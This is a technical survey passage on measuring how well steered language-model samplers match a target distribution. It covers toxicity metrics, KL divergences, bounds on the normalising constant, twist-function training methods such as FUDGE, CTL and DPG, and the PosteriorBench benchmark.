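In the toxicity experiments with DExperts and MuCoLa, the score for each prompt was the toxicity of the most toxic of its 25 continuations. A method that answered every prompt with the same bland sentence would score very well on this measure.

The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation also distinguishes poorly between high toxicity rates. If 20% of a method's continuations are toxic, 99.6% of prompts yield at least one toxic text among 25. If 90% are toxic, practically all prompts do. At low rates, the share depends mostly on the number of continuations. When 1% of continuations are toxic, 22% of prompts yield a toxic text among 25 continuations, and nearly all do among 1,000. Angell and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them with a single greedy decoding,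 and to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples.

Taking the maximum also amplifies the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, a method that produces nothing toxic will still have at least one flagged text for 40% of prompts.

A sampler can match the target on all four scores and still have the wrong distribution. Suppose the target σ consists of positive film reviews, half about comedies and half about dramas, and both halves are equally predictable, varied and free of toxicity. A sampler that produces only the comedy reviews would match σ on success rate, perplexity and maximum toxicity, and also on distinct-n if the sample is too small for texts to recur. Its total variation distance from σ would be 0.5.

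### Direct tests against the target

Some tests compare the output distribution q with σ itself, but each has its own requirements and blind spots.

| Test | Requirements | Possible blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | A model with few enough texts to list | Errors specific to long texts or large vocabularies |
| Comparison with rejection samples | An attribute that the base model produces often enough | Features that nobody counts; rare kinds of text |
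| Comparison of energy distributions | Exact samples and the energy of every text | Wrong proportions among texts with similar energies |
| KL divergence | q(x) for every text, an estimate of Z and, for KL(σ‖q), exact samples | Kinds of text missing from the samples |

Exact enumeration has no sampling noise, so enumerating the five-token Ising model could show that MuCoLa's error would remain however long the sampler ran. But the method applies only to toy models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens.

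Rejection sampling allows the same comparison on real language models. Xun and colleagues generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, so that even a 1-in-100,000 behaviour would appear about 500 times per prompt. To limit computation, they used a model with 0.8 billion parameters, responses of at most 50 tokens and behaviours that a simple text pattern can detect. For each task, they set aside 250 exact samples as a reference. A kind of text that makes up 1% of the target distribution has an 8% chance of being missing from such a set, and one that makes up 0.1% has a 78% chance.

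Comparing energies does not require q(x), so it suits Markov chain methods such as MuCoLa. Du and colleagues' energy traces are an example of this comparison. Comparing the whole distribution of energies is better than comparing only the averages. The mixture of repetitive and garbled text has the right average energy, but a histogram of its energies would reveal the problem. Even a histogram would not detect the sampler that writes only about comedies.

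For KL divergence, the importance weight w(x) = p(x)φ(x)/q(x) is enough to compute both directions once Z is known:

KL(q‖σ) = log Z − average of log w(x) over texts from q

KL(σ‖q) = average of log w(x) over texts from σ − log Z

In the two-token example, log Z is −0.693. The average of log w is −0.785 over FUDGE's texts and −0.621 over exact samples, which gives divergences of 0.092 and 0.072. An error in log Z raises one divergence and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum doesn't depend on Z. The ranking of methods by either divergence doesn't depend on Z either, and Loula and colleagues relied on this when they compared methods by log Z − KL(q‖σ).

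With a yes-or-no attribute, a single failed text makes KL(q‖σ) infinite. Xun and colleagues therefore measure the success rate separately and compute the divergences for successful texts only. They also cap each text's contribution to KL(σ‖q) at 50 nats, so that one text the sampler cannot write does not dominate the result.

### Bounding Z from both sides

Because KL divergences are never negative, the formulas imply that the average of log w is at most log Z over texts from q and at least log Z over texts from σ. Zhao and colleagues use this to trap log Z between two bounds, which they tighten by averaging weights within batches of K texts:

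- **Lower bound:** draw K texts from the steering method, average their weights and take the logarithm. Repeat and average the results.
- **Upper bound:** do the same, but replace one text in each batch with an exact sample from σ.

For FUDGE with the faulty classifier, where Z is 0.5, the bounds close in quickly:

| Texts per batch (K) | Lower bound on Z | Upper bound on Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.538 |
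| 2 | 0.481 | 0.517 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.503 |

The gap between the logarithms of the bounds also limits the error of importance resampling with K texts per run, measured as the sum of the two KL divergences between its output and σ. For K = 2, the gap is 0.072 and the true sum is 0.029. The main contribution of Zhao and colleagues here is an upper bound for sequential Monte Carlo, in which the exact sample replaces one particle and resampling always keeps at least one copy of it.

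The upper bound needs an exact sample because the method's own texts may all come from the part of the target that the method covers. In the example of a behaviour with two forms, the lower bound with batches of 1,000 texts is about 0.05%. Half of the exact samples have the neglected form, whose weight of 50 raises the upper bound to about 0.5%. The wide gap between the bounds reveals a problem that the weights alone did not. One exact sample is enough for a valid bound on average, but if it has the common form, the problem stays hidden. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 20 runs, each with a randomly chosen exact sample.

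Rejection sampling can supply the exact samples. For infilling, where the model has to write a passage that leads into a given continuation, it takes less compute to have the base model generate a whole text and split it in two. The first part is then an exact sample of what could precede the second.

### Twist functions and how to train them

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to compare FUDGE with other methods that learn to score prefixes. They call such a score a twist function, ψ(s), a term from sequential Monte Carlo. FUDGE's prefix classifier is one example. The best twist function is the exact score V(s), up to a constant factor for each prefix length.

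FUDGE's training is one way to learn twists. The base model completes a prefix s to give a text x, and the loss is

−φ(x) · log ψ(s) − (1 − φ(x)) · log(1 − ψ(s))

where φ(x) is the probability that x has the attribute.

Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive twist learning (CTL), which aims to give prefixes the right proportions. For each length, it minimises the KL divergence from the target's prefixes to those of the base model reweighted by the twist. Each update raises the scores of prefixes from the target and lowers those of prefixes that the current twist produces too often. When no exact samples are available, CTL approximates both groups with importance-weighted samples.

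They also tested four other methods. SIXO trains the twist to distinguish the target's prefixes from the base model's. A method from reinforcement learning (RL in the table below) makes each prefix's score agree with the average score one token later. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train the sampler q directly, DPG by minimising KL(σ‖q) and PPO by minimising KL(q‖σ).

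*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) notes that a badly trained twist can be worse than none. In the two-token example, a twist of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B would start 90% of texts with A, which is further from the correct 10% than the base model's 50%.

### Both divergences on four tasks

The comparison used very small models and short texts, which made exact samples affordable:

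- **Toxicity:** a model trained on simple children's stories wrote 20 tokens, and the potential was a classifier's probability that the text was toxic.
- **Sentiment:** GPT2-Medium continued "I bought this" with ten tokens, and the potential was the probability of a one-star review.
- **Infilling:** the story model wrote 15 tokens to fit the ten that followed. A shorter version had two tokens to write and one to fit.

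Each cell gives KL(q‖σ) and then KL(σ‖q), in nats. For the twist methods, q is the plain token-by-token sampler, without resampling.

| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling, 15 tokens | Infilling, 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 | 2.62 / 0.90 |
| CTL | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 | 0.47 / 0.25 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 | 0.47 / 0.25 |
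| RL | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 | 0.42 / 0.15 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 | 0.16 / 0.14 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 | 0.52 / 1.09 |

FUDGE had the highest KL(q‖σ) on every task except sentiment, where PPO was about level with it. The consequences are largest for 15-token infilling, where importance resampling would need roughly 400 million texts from FUDGE and about 130 from DPG, by the rule that the number of texts grows with e^KL(σ‖q).

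These figures come from a fixed training budget, and FUDGE's loss has the correct twist as its optimum, so they reflect each method's learning speed more than what it could eventually achieve. In the two-token infilling task, Zhao and colleagues observed that FUDGE learned notably more slowly, probably because its loss requires matching the actual value of V, while sampling depends only on the ratios between candidates.

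The measurements are fairly precise. For toxicity and sentiment, Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 texts from each method and 2,000 exact samples, and the 95% confidence intervals on the averages were generally between 0.05 and 0.10 nats. But results varied between training runs, especially for PPO on sentiment, where the 95% margin over five runs was 0.31 for KL(q‖σ). CTL's lead over DPG in KL(σ‖q) on the toxicity task, 1.07 against 1.12, is too small to be meaningful.

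Zhao and colleagues concluded that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available for training, as in infilling, and that CTL may be preferable when they are not. In a separate comparison on toxicity with equal numbers of training samples, DPG's KL(σ‖q) was 2.48 when trained on approximate samples and 1.50 when trained on exact ones. However, exact samples take much longer to collect.

Another test used a stricter potential, which accepted a story only if the classifier was at least 99% sure it was toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts per accepted story. Importance sampling from the base model generally found no acceptable stories, so its lower bound on Z was useless. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists brought the lower and upper bounds together given enough particles, even when the base model proposed the tokens. When the twists also guided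 the choice of tokens, this took orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no further difference.

### Missing text and unwanted text

KL(σ‖q) is high when a sampler q rarely writes kinds of text that are common under the target σ, and KL(q‖σ) is high when it often writes kinds that are rare under σ. Suppose the target has two equally common kinds of text, and a sampler writes the second kind only once in a million texts. Its KL(σ‖q) is 6.2 nats because half of the target is almost absent from its output, but its KL(q‖σ) is only 0.69 because nearly everything it writes is common under σ. Another sampler draws from σ half of the time and otherwise writes texts that together make up a millionth of the target. Its KL(q‖σ) is 6.2 nats and its KL(σ‖q) is 0.69.

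In the 15-token infilling task, PPO had a lower KL(q‖σ) than CTL but a higher KL(σ‖q). Someone who measured only KL(q‖σ) would have preferred PPO and missed that it covers the target less well. CTL's higher KL(q‖σ) means more of its text fits the continuation badly. In one published example, its text ended with "Mia liked to" just before the given words "others and make them feel safe".

Xun and colleagues found a clear case of missing text in another task, where the model had to name social networking tools in a response that mentioned ChatGPT. CTL succeeded 83% of the time with a KL(q‖σ) of 3.9, but its KL(σ‖q) was 23.7. Its responses mentioning ChatGPT were fairly plausible for this model but covered little of the variety in those the model writes on its own.

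"Unwanted" here means improbable under σ, not bad. The base model is small and often generates confused text, so the exact samples in this benchmark include a review of *The Old Man and the Sea* that mentions sea goblins, and a sampler that wrote better reviews would have a worse divergence.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later papers represent and train the twist differently. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a language model as the sampler and derives the twists from its probabilities, so generation needs only one model. Bounds from simple importance sampling still apply. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) extends CTL with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

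*PosteriorBench* is the most demanding comparison of such methods. The unsteered model's success rate on its 21 tasks ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and a sampler must reach at least 10%. *PosteriorBench* did not test FUDGE or MuCoLa, but it did test CTL, a close relative of FUDGE that uses a small network to adjust a frozen model's next-token probabilities.

No method reached low divergences with few model runs. System prompts and steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activations, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, with their divergences still high. Fine-tuning on rejection samples caught up with them after about a million runs and kept improving. At higher run counts, almost every earlier training method, including CTL, had higher divergences in both directions than this fine-tuning did with the same number of runs.

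This looks less favourable to CTL than the earlier results, but the methods had less information to learn from. In the toxicity and sentiment tasks, Zhao and colleagues used a classifier's probability as the potential, so the methods could learn how close even a failed text was to passing. In *PosteriorBench*, they learn only whether each text passed, and on the eight rarest tasks fewer than one in 10,000 of the base model's texts pass.

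Xun and colleagues mixed samplers' next-token probabilities with the base model's, for some or all of the text. This lowered both divergences for every method they tried it on. They suggest that the samplers had pushed the model too hard towards the behaviour.

The benchmark also tested ways of choosing between samplers without exact samples. The best signal adds the logarithm of the success rate to the average log weight of the successful texts, which estimates log Z − KL(q‖σ). In a wider test on 108 combinations of prompt and behaviour, choosing by success rate gave higher divergences than choosing by any other signal compared. The best signal cannot detect missing kinds of text, because it is computed only from the sampler's own output. Drawing from a mixture of up to 16 highly ranked prompts instead of the best one reduced KL(σ‖q) and left KL(q‖σ) about the same.

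Xun and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, using system prompts and steering vectors but no training, and the divergences were still high. They also tested two behaviours that only a language model could judge, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens from the small model. Every method did worse on these than on the main tasks, partly because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a text.
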